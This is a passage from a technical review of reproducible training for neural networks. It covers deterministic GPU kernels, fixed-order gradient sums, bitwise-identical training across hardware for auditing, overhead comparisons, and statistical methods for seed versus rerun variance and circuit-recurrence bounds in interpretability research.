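With the causal restriction, more queries use the early keys than the late ones, so some cores have more work than others. DASH balances the work by pairing the longest tasks with the shortest. If computing one contribution takes time c, adding it takes time r, and there are n key blocks, then in a simplified model of the GPU each attention head takes about n(c + r) under the original schedule and (n + 1)(c + r)/2 under the new one. The new schedule is nearly twice as fast.

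The gains on real hardware were smaller. On NVIDIA H800 GPUs, DASH raised the throughput of the deterministic backward pass by at most 28%. The model leaves out the time cores take to signal one another and the limited number of registers, the fastest storage on the chip. With large attention heads, the paired schedule needed too many registers, and a simpler schedule that processes the query blocks in reverse was faster. For a complete transformer block, the average speedup was about 5%.

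These speedups are relative to FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode. Even if the largest speedup (1.28×) occurred where that mode was slowest (62.1% of nondeterministic throughput), the backward pass would reach only about 80% of nondeterministic throughput.

#### Sums across GPUs

Training on several machines also requires adding their gradients in a fixed order. For OPEN-1B, a language model whose training anyone can check step by step, Donaghy and colleagues add them in pairs. With four machines, machine 1 exchanges gradients with machine 2, and machine 3 with machine 4. Each machine adds the two gradients, and the pairs then exchange and add their totals. Every machine ends with (g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄), where gᵢ is the gradient from machine i.

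This took 1.13 times as long as NVIDIA's standard method with two machines, 1.59 times with four and 3.54 times with six. Six machines need extra rounds because six is not a power of two.

The training data must also arrive in the same order. Donaghy and colleagues number all the pieces of training text before dividing them among the GPUs, so each piece keeps its place in the sequence even if a change in the GPU count means a different GPU loads it.

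### The same bits on different hardware

With deterministic settings, training runs can produce identical networks on GPUs of the same type but different networks on different types. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) observed this with an image classifier and GPT-2 in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*.

The aim was to let an auditor check a company that trains models for clients. The auditor repeats the training to find out whether the company followed the agreed procedure or, for example, added data that creates a backdoor. Both sides save hashes of the weights at regular checkpoints. If the final hashes differ, a binary search finds the first checkpoint where the runs differ, in about ten comparisons for 1,000 checkpoints. The check is useless if two honest runs can produce different weights.

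Srivastava and colleagues compute each layer in 64-bit arithmetic and round its outputs to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs affect only the last few bits of the 64-bit results, so rounding removes most of them. But two nearly equal results can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999999 becomes 2 and 2.5000001 becomes 3. The company therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds the same way.

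With this method, training a 50-layer ResNet and fine-tuning GPT-2 each produced exactly the same weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step, but the compressed record took 96 megabytes per step for the ResNet and 20 for GPT-2.

#### Controlling every operation

OPEN-1B's software instead performs the same operations on all hardware. It adds in a fixed order, rounds each product before adding it, and replaces the smallest numbers with zero, as Apple's GPUs do. It calculates each random number from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how the hardware divides the work. An auditor can then repeat any training step on a single consumer GPU, a CPU or an Apple computer.

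Donaghy and colleagues trained the model, which has 1.6 billion weights, on 400 billion tokens using six machines with eight NVIDIA H100 GPUs each. They used 8-bit integers for much of the arithmetic because this was about 1.8 times as fast on one machine as a reproducible bfloat16 version. The choice affected the model's final loss, which was about 0.2 higher than that of a comparison model trained with ordinary PyTorch in bfloat16.

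RepDL, a software library that Xie, Zhang and Chen introduced in 2025, also aims for identical results on different machines. According to Yang and colleagues, it fixes the order of operations and requires correct rounding, which means each operation must return the representable number nearest to the exact answer. Two implementations that meet this requirement therefore give the same result.

#### Making the order irrelevant

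*CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a fixed summation order does not guarantee identical results if GPUs from different manufacturers round the intermediate results of low-precision matrix multiplication differently. Its method avoids intermediate rounding, so the order no longer affects the result. This is possible because float32 can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly.

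The method applies to MXFP4, a format that stores numbers in four bits and gives each group of 32 a common scale, which is a power of two. Every number in a row is then a whole multiple of some small unit. Let aₖ and bₖ be these multiples for the two rows that a matrix multiplication combines. If

Σₖ |aₖbₖ| < 2²⁴

then no partial sum can exceed the limit, and every order gives the same exact total, as long as the scales themselves are not extremely large or small. If all the groups in a row have the same scale, for example, the multiples are at most 12. A sum of 4,096 products can then reach at most 4,096 × 144 = 589,824, far below 2²⁴, which is about 16.8 million. Groups with very different scales can exceed the limit.

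CertiSum checks the condition using quick upper bounds, such as the largest |aₖ| multiplied by the sum of the |bₖ|. If no bound is low enough, it recomputes the result exactly with a slower method. When the researchers trained on web text, 99.2% of matrix-multiplication results needed no more than the 24 bits available in float32. However, CertiSum uses the exact method from the start for attention and for nearly all weight gradients, where the quick check seldom succeeds.

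Rhyner and colleagues trained a language model with 8 billion weights for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and the losses, weights and optimizer states matched bit for bit. They also matched when the researchers changed the number of AMD GPUs and the division of work during training. With the manufacturers' usual kernels, the AMD and NVIDIA losses differed from the first step, by a median of 0.75% on web text. The experiment was too short to test whether exact agreement survives the hardware faults and software changes of a run lasting months.

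### Costs and their conditions

The reported costs range from about 1% to more than tenfold:

| Method | What it makes repeatable | Reported cost | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow's deterministic mode (Zhuang and colleagues, 2021) | Reruns on the same type of GPU | Up to 746% overhead | Image classifiers on GPUs now several generations old |
| Custom pooling gradient (Shkolnikov) | One operation | About 1% more training time | A small network for heart recordings |
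| PyTorch's general setting (earlier work cited by Shkolnikov) | All operations the setting covers | 20–30% overhead | Shkolnikov did not measure it |
| FlashAttention-3's deterministic mode (Qiang and colleagues) | Attention backward pass | Up to 37.9% lower throughput | Compared with its nondeterministic mode |
| Recorded rounding (Srivastava and colleagues) | Training on three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2–1.4 times the training time | Up to 1.7 times for the auditor |
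| CertiSum (Rhyner and colleagues) | Training on AMD and NVIDIA, with different numbers of GPUs | 11.8–60.5% more time per step | Larger inputs on AMD GPUs, compared with inexact MXFP4 |
| OPEN-1B's software in bfloat16 (Donaghy and colleagues) | Training on CPUs and on NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 12.2 times slower | One machine with eight H100 GPUs, compared with ordinary PyTorch |
| OPEN-1B's software with 8-bit numbers | The same | 5.2 times slower | Six such machines, compared with ordinary PyTorch in bfloat16 |

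The percentages are not directly comparable. A 37.9% drop in throughput means that the attention backward pass takes about 61% longer, but that pass is only part of a training step. The 746% figure is mainly historical, because newer libraries have faster deterministic kernels. Rhyner and colleagues cite a reported overhead of 2% for deterministic training with Megatron Core, NVIDIA's software for training large language models.

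Much of the variation in overhead comes from differences in how much each method makes repeatable. For EasyScale, a system that keeps results the same when the number of GPUs changes, Rhyner and colleagues list an overhead below 1% on one type of GPU and 236% across types. On one machine, OPEN-1B's bfloat16 software reached 3.3% of the GPUs' theoretical peak, compared with 40.5% for ordinary PyTorch. The 8-bit version used for the actual training reached 5.9% on one machine and 5.1% on six.

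Those figures exclude the slowdown from the hashes that Donaghy and colleagues recorded at every step. Hashing took about six seconds per step and reduced throughput on six machines by a further 22%. The researchers expect to avoid most of this delay by calculating the hashes on the GPUs instead of copying the weights to the CPU.

### What a repeatable run can show

Deterministic training is most clearly useful for debugging. If the loss jumps at step 40,000, a deterministic rerun from a saved checkpoint reproduces the jump, and engineers can inspect the calculation just before it. *DeepSeek-V4* gives this as one reason for its deterministic kernels. Programmers can also test a new kernel by requiring bitwise identical output, whereas a test that tolerates small differences may miss real errors.

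Reproducible training also makes audits possible. If every step of OPEN-1B's training matches its published hash, the weights must have come from the published data and code. An audit does not show that the data is harmless or that the developer didn't train with many seeds and publish only the best result.

Determinism also lets researchers compare two versions of a program exactly. If deterministic runs differ after a researcher changes one line, the change must have caused the difference. But this doesn't show that the change generally has that effect, because even a change that makes the network neither better nor worse on average can set off the same instability as Summers and Dinneen's one-bit changes.

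A repeatable comparison can still greatly overstate the typical benefit of a method, as one did for Shkolnikov's classifiers for heart recordings. In that comparison, which used a fixed batch order, a network with calculated initial weights had an average AUROC of 0.959, while one with random initial weights had 0.928, a gap of 3.1 percentage points. Across 20 runs of each kind, the average gap was 0.6 points for one architecture and 0.9 for the other.

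A deterministic program returns the same outcome every time, but that outcome may be unusual among those its configuration could produce. Shkolnikov's fully deterministic version of one network scored 0.966 on the standard test set, while 20 runs with different batch orders averaged 0.959. The deterministic procedure averaged 0.941 when Shkolnikov repeated it on three splits of the data.

A new library or GPU can also produce a different result that is just as repeatable. In the reinforcement-learning experiment described earlier, repeating runs on only one execution setup would not have revealed the large differences between setups.

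The same applies to circuits. If a researcher finds a certain set of frequencies in a deterministically trained network, a hundred reruns in the same numerical environment will all produce that same network. The reruns confirm that the program is repeatable, but they count as only one run when estimating how often training produces those frequencies.

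## How many runs to train and what to report

Rounding affects runs with different seeds as well as reruns of one seed, so the spread between seeds doesn't show how much of the variation comes from the seed. To measure that, researchers have to vary the seed and run each seed several times.

### Separating seeds from reruns

Suppose a researcher trains with S seeds and runs each one R times on the same kind of hardware, with the same software and without deterministic settings. Let yₛᵣ be the result of run r with seed s, such as its test accuracy. The average for seed s is ȳₛ, and the average of all runs is ȳ. The calculation uses two mean squares:

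between seeds: MS_B = R Σₛ (ȳₛ − ȳ)² / (S − 1)

within seeds: MS_W = Σₛ Σᵣ (yₛᵣ − ȳₛ)² / (S(R − 1))

MS_W estimates the variance between reruns. MS_B contains rerun variance too, because an average of only R reruns is itself uncertain. Its expected value is the rerun variance plus R times the seed variance, so

seed variance = (MS_B − MS_W) / R

For example, let R = 4, MS_B = 0.0012 and MS_W = 0.0004. The seed variance is then 0.0008/4 = 0.0002, and the rerun variance is 0.0004. Using the same seed for every run would leave two thirds of the total variance of 0.0006. If the results are accuracies, the standard deviation would fall only from 2.4 to 2.0 percentage points.

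These estimates are unreliable with too few seeds. If the seed had no effect and the results were normally distributed, MS_B would still be at least three times MS_W in slightly more than 5% of experiments with five seeds, and in about 1% with ten. The estimated seed variance can also be negative, which means the experiment detected no effect of the seed.

Repeating runs with the same seed helps separate the variance due to nondeterminism from the variance due to the seed, but it is an inefficient way to estimate an average. With the variances above, the average of 20 runs from 20 seeds has a variance of 0.0006/20 = 0.00003. With five seeds and four runs per seed, the average has a variance of 0.0002/5 + 0.0004/20 = 0.00006, twice as large.

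Researchers can extend the design to other sources of variation. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents trained in simulated grid worlds, separates differences between training seeds from differences between maps and from evaluation noise. Evaluation noise occurs when the same weights give different outcomes on the same map. The study then calculates how precise the average would be with different numbers of seeds, maps and evaluations. The same design can separate variation in an interpretability analysis from variation in training.

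The share of variance due to reruns has to be measured separately for each quantity. In the image generator that Dufour and colleagues studied, reruns accounted for only about 1% of the variance in the quality score (0.047²/0.438²), even though their weights differed.

### Pairing runs by seed

Researchers often compare two training methods by running both with the same seeds and averaging the differences. If a seed gives both methods an unusually good start, that advantage cancels out. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the gain for n seeds per method:

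Var(paired) = Var(independent) − (2/n) Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

If two methods' results with the same seed have equal variance and correlation ρ, pairing runs by seed multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − ρ. At a correlation of 0.9, one pair of runs is as informative about the difference as ten unpaired runs of each method.

Sharma tested pairing runs by seed in a simulated economy of 100 households, where a learning program set tax policy. Across 22 seeds, results with and without a universal basic income had correlations between 0.68 and 0.99. In one comparison, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on wealth inequality was −0.052 to −0.027 with pairing and −0.097 to 0.018 without it, so only the paired analysis detected a reduction.

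Sharma's assumption that the seed determines all the randomness in a run fails when reruns with the same seed diverge. In the worked example, the seed contributes one third of the variance, so two runs of the same method with the same seed have a correlation of only 1/3. If the seed affects two different methods equally, their correlation is also 1/3, and 20 paired runs compare them only as precisely as 30 unpaired ones. If the methods respond differently to the seed, the gain from pairing is usually smaller.

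Ootani's paired runs show how much the gain from pairing can vary. The correlation between paired outcomes, calculated from the published counts, was 0.58 when comparing one thread with four, but only 0.23 when comparing the CPU with the GPU. A paired run was therefore worth about 2.4 unpaired runs in the thread experiment and 1.3 in the device experiment.

Deterministic settings remove the rerun variance but do not necessarily restore the advantage of pairing, because a change of method can make runs diverge just as a rounding difference can. Pairing should work better when the runs are short or start from a stable pretrained network. It usually does no harm, because the variance is the same as for independent runs when the correlation is zero and higher only when the correlation is negative.

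When an experiment compares branches that start from the same checkpoint, nondeterministic kernels could cause a difference between them. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) checks for this before measuring any difference. It runs an unchanged branch twice from checkpoints early, midway and late in training, and the two copies must match bit for bit in their weights, optimizer state and logits.

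### What a count of runs supports

Many interpretability findings have a yes-or-no outcome, because a network either contains a certain circuit or does not. If training produces the circuit with probability p, then n independent runs all contain it with probability pⁿ. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

p = 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent runs, all with the circuit | Lower bound on the rate |
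|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

If all ten trained networks have a circuit, that result is still compatible with a quarter of runs lacking it. If one of the ten lacks it, the lower bound on the share of runs that have the circuit falls to 61%. Comparing two rates is harder. Ootani estimates that a rate from ten seeds is uncertain by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points in either direction, and treats differences below about 30 points as noise.

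In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) trained a transformer with 51 million weights from six seeds on short stories mixed with a task that required recalling a code word from earlier in the text. All six networks learned the task, so the lower bound on the success rate is 61%, but each used different attention heads. In one network, removing four heads from the first layer reduced accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four others from that layer had no effect. The six runs are good evidence that this training usually teaches the task, but they give no reason to expect a seventh network to use the same-numbered heads.

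A network that suggested a hypothesis should not also count as a test of it. If a researcher defines a circuit by studying one of six networks and then finds it in the other five, the appropriate bound is the one for five networks (55%), not six (61%).

#### When reruns count as independent

Whether reruns count as independent depends on the claim. For a claim about one seed on one type of hardware and software, nondeterministic reruns are separate trials, while any number of deterministic reruns count as one run. Ten successes in ten nondeterministic reruns give a lower bound of 74% on that seed's success rate.

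For a claim about seeds in general, reruns of one seed are only partly independent, because they share their initial weights and data order. When researchers estimate an average, S seeds with R reruns each are worth about

SR / (1 + (R − 1)ρ)

independent runs, where ρ is the seed's share of the variance. With ρ = 1/3, five seeds with four reruns each are worth ten independent runs, not 20. This formula does not apply directly to the lower bound on a circuit's rate. A cautious researcher would choose one run per seed in advance and use a bound based on five runs.

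Similarly, twenty fine-tuning seeds that start from one pretrained network can show how reliably fine-tuning that network produces a circuit, but they include only one pretraining run.

### What a paper should state

A reader needs the following information to judge how far a finding from trained networks extends:

| What to state | Reason |
|---|---|
| The number of seeds, what each seed controls, and the number of reruns per seed, including failed runs | Readers can calculate a rate and its uncertainty, and see whether the experiment can separate seed variance from rerun variance |
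| How the authors chose the network they display | The best or clearest of many networks may be unusual |
| The type and number of GPUs, and the driver and library versions | Any of these can change the result, even with deterministic settings |
| The determinism settings, and whether a rerun matched bit for bit | Readers can tell whether reruns are new evidence or copies |
| Which details varied between runs and which recurred | Readers know what to look for in another network |

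The choice of which trained network to report can affect results as much as a real improvement in method. Dufour and colleagues found that a run with a lucky seed could reach the same image-quality score with as little as half the computation of a run with an unlucky one. If a paper shows only its best run, readers may mistake a lucky seed for a more efficient method. Generating more images from that run's network would measure its score more precisely but would not show how unusual the score was among training runs.

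A small spread in an overall score can hide larger spreads in its components. According to *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026), Pham and colleagues found that hardware and software effects alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on a single class by up to 52.4%. Although these are maximum rather than typical values, they are a reason to report the spread of every quantity a conclusion depends on.

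Trott distinguishes five properties of a circuit that may recur in another network: what its components do, where they are, when they develop, how they interact with other components, and what geometric pattern they form in the weights or internal values. A paper can report these separately, as Trott did for the timing and position of the previous-token heads described earlier. Across nine seeds at each of four model sizes, the heads generally emerged after about 1,000 training steps, while their positions varied more than their timing.

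#### Conference requirements

Conferences already require some of this information. The submission template for NeurIPS (2026), a major machine-learning conference, contains a mandatory checklist, and organizers reject papers without it before review. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. They may answer "no" about error bars, for example, if repeating the experiment would take too much compute. If they release code, the instructions should include the exact command and software environment needed to reproduce the results.

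Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, describes how the checklist's question about error bars has changed. In 2023, the checklist asked whether authors had reported error bars, for instance across random seeds, or other information about statistical significance. In 2024, the organizers added that authors should state which factors of variability the error bars capture. Recht thinks it is reasonable to check whether a result is stable but objects to the growing number of statistical rules.

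Error bars from one run per seed would satisfy the 2023 wording, but they combine seed variance with rerun variance. Version 2.0 of the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* is more specific about the number of runs and calls for the exact number of training and evaluation runs, a measure of variation and a description of the computing infrastructure. A study could meet all three requirements without repeating any seed, so one that makes claims about reruns needs to report more.

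### Weights and seeds

Releasing the trained weights lets other researchers examine the same network. They may not be able to reproduce it from the seed and code alone, because the seed does not control the order of additions and can produce different random draws on other hardware.

In their pretraining reruns, Chang and colleagues used the released model's exact initial weights and data order but could not match its GPU type or library versions. After training, the cosine similarity between the first rerun's weights and the original's was only 0.11. Identical weights would give 1, and two released models with different seeds had a similarity of 0.0004. Someone given only the seed would have studied a very different set of weights.

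NeurIPS accepts releasing a checkpoint as one way to make results reproducible. For an interpretability paper, this is often the best way, provided the authors also release the analysis code and its settings. If the paper makes a claim about when a circuit develops, they also need to release checkpoints from throughout training.

The seed and training code are still worth releasing because others can use them to train more networks and measure how often a finding recurs. A single released network is not enough to measure this, so authors who trained several should release all of them, including those that lack the circuit.

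### Cost and public collections of models

Repeated training takes little time for small models. One of Ootani's typical runs took 67 seconds on a CPU, less than half the time it took on a GPU. At that speed, five seeds with four reruns each would take about 22 minutes.

The compute needed rises quickly with model size. Chang and colleagues pretrained a model with a billion weights repeatedly, and each run took about 745 GPU-hours, or four days on eight NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The same design of 20 runs would need nearly 15,000 GPU-hours. They cite a project by Madaan and colleagues that trained ten models with 7 billion weights, each taking about 15,000 GPU-hours on older A100 GPUs.

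Researchers who can't afford this can use public collections of models that others have already trained from several seeds:

| Collection | Models | What varies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias | Pythia language models, including nine seeds at each of four sizes from 14 to 410 million weights | The pretraining seed, with the same training data |
| DataDecide | Three models with a billion weights for each of 25 datasets, and smaller models | The dataset, and a seed that sets both initial weights and data order |
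| MultiBERTs | Copies of the language model BERT | The pretraining seed, with several fine-tuning seeds for each pretrained model |

Training even a few models per condition can prevent mistakes. Chang and colleagues used DataDecide to rank pairs of datasets by how often the resulting models failed to refuse harmful requests. In 23.4% of comparisons, using one model per dataset reversed the ranking obtained from all six models per dataset. Using three pretraining runs instead of one reduced the standard error of a dataset's average rate from 3.44 to 1.99 percentage points.

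These collections use each seed only once, so they can't separate the effects of the seed from those of nondeterminism. In the worked example, such a collection would show the total variance of 0.0006 but not that 0.0004 of it would remain with a fixed seed. Rerunning even one model with the same seed gives a first estimate of the share that remains, as Chang and colleagues' two reruns did for refusals.

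Experiments that vary one part of the seed at a time also need a baseline with every seed fixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five 300-million-parameter language models in each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both initial weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did, and 0.0072 when only the data order did. If these two sources were independent and there were no others, their variances would add to give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The observed value is lower, possibly because either source alone triggers much the same instability, but five models per condition are too few to establish this. A fourth condition with both seeds fixed would measure the spread that remains without deliberate randomness.

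Researchers don't need to separate the effects of seeds and rounding if they want to know how often training produces a circuit, rather than why runs differ. The right spread to measure then includes both.
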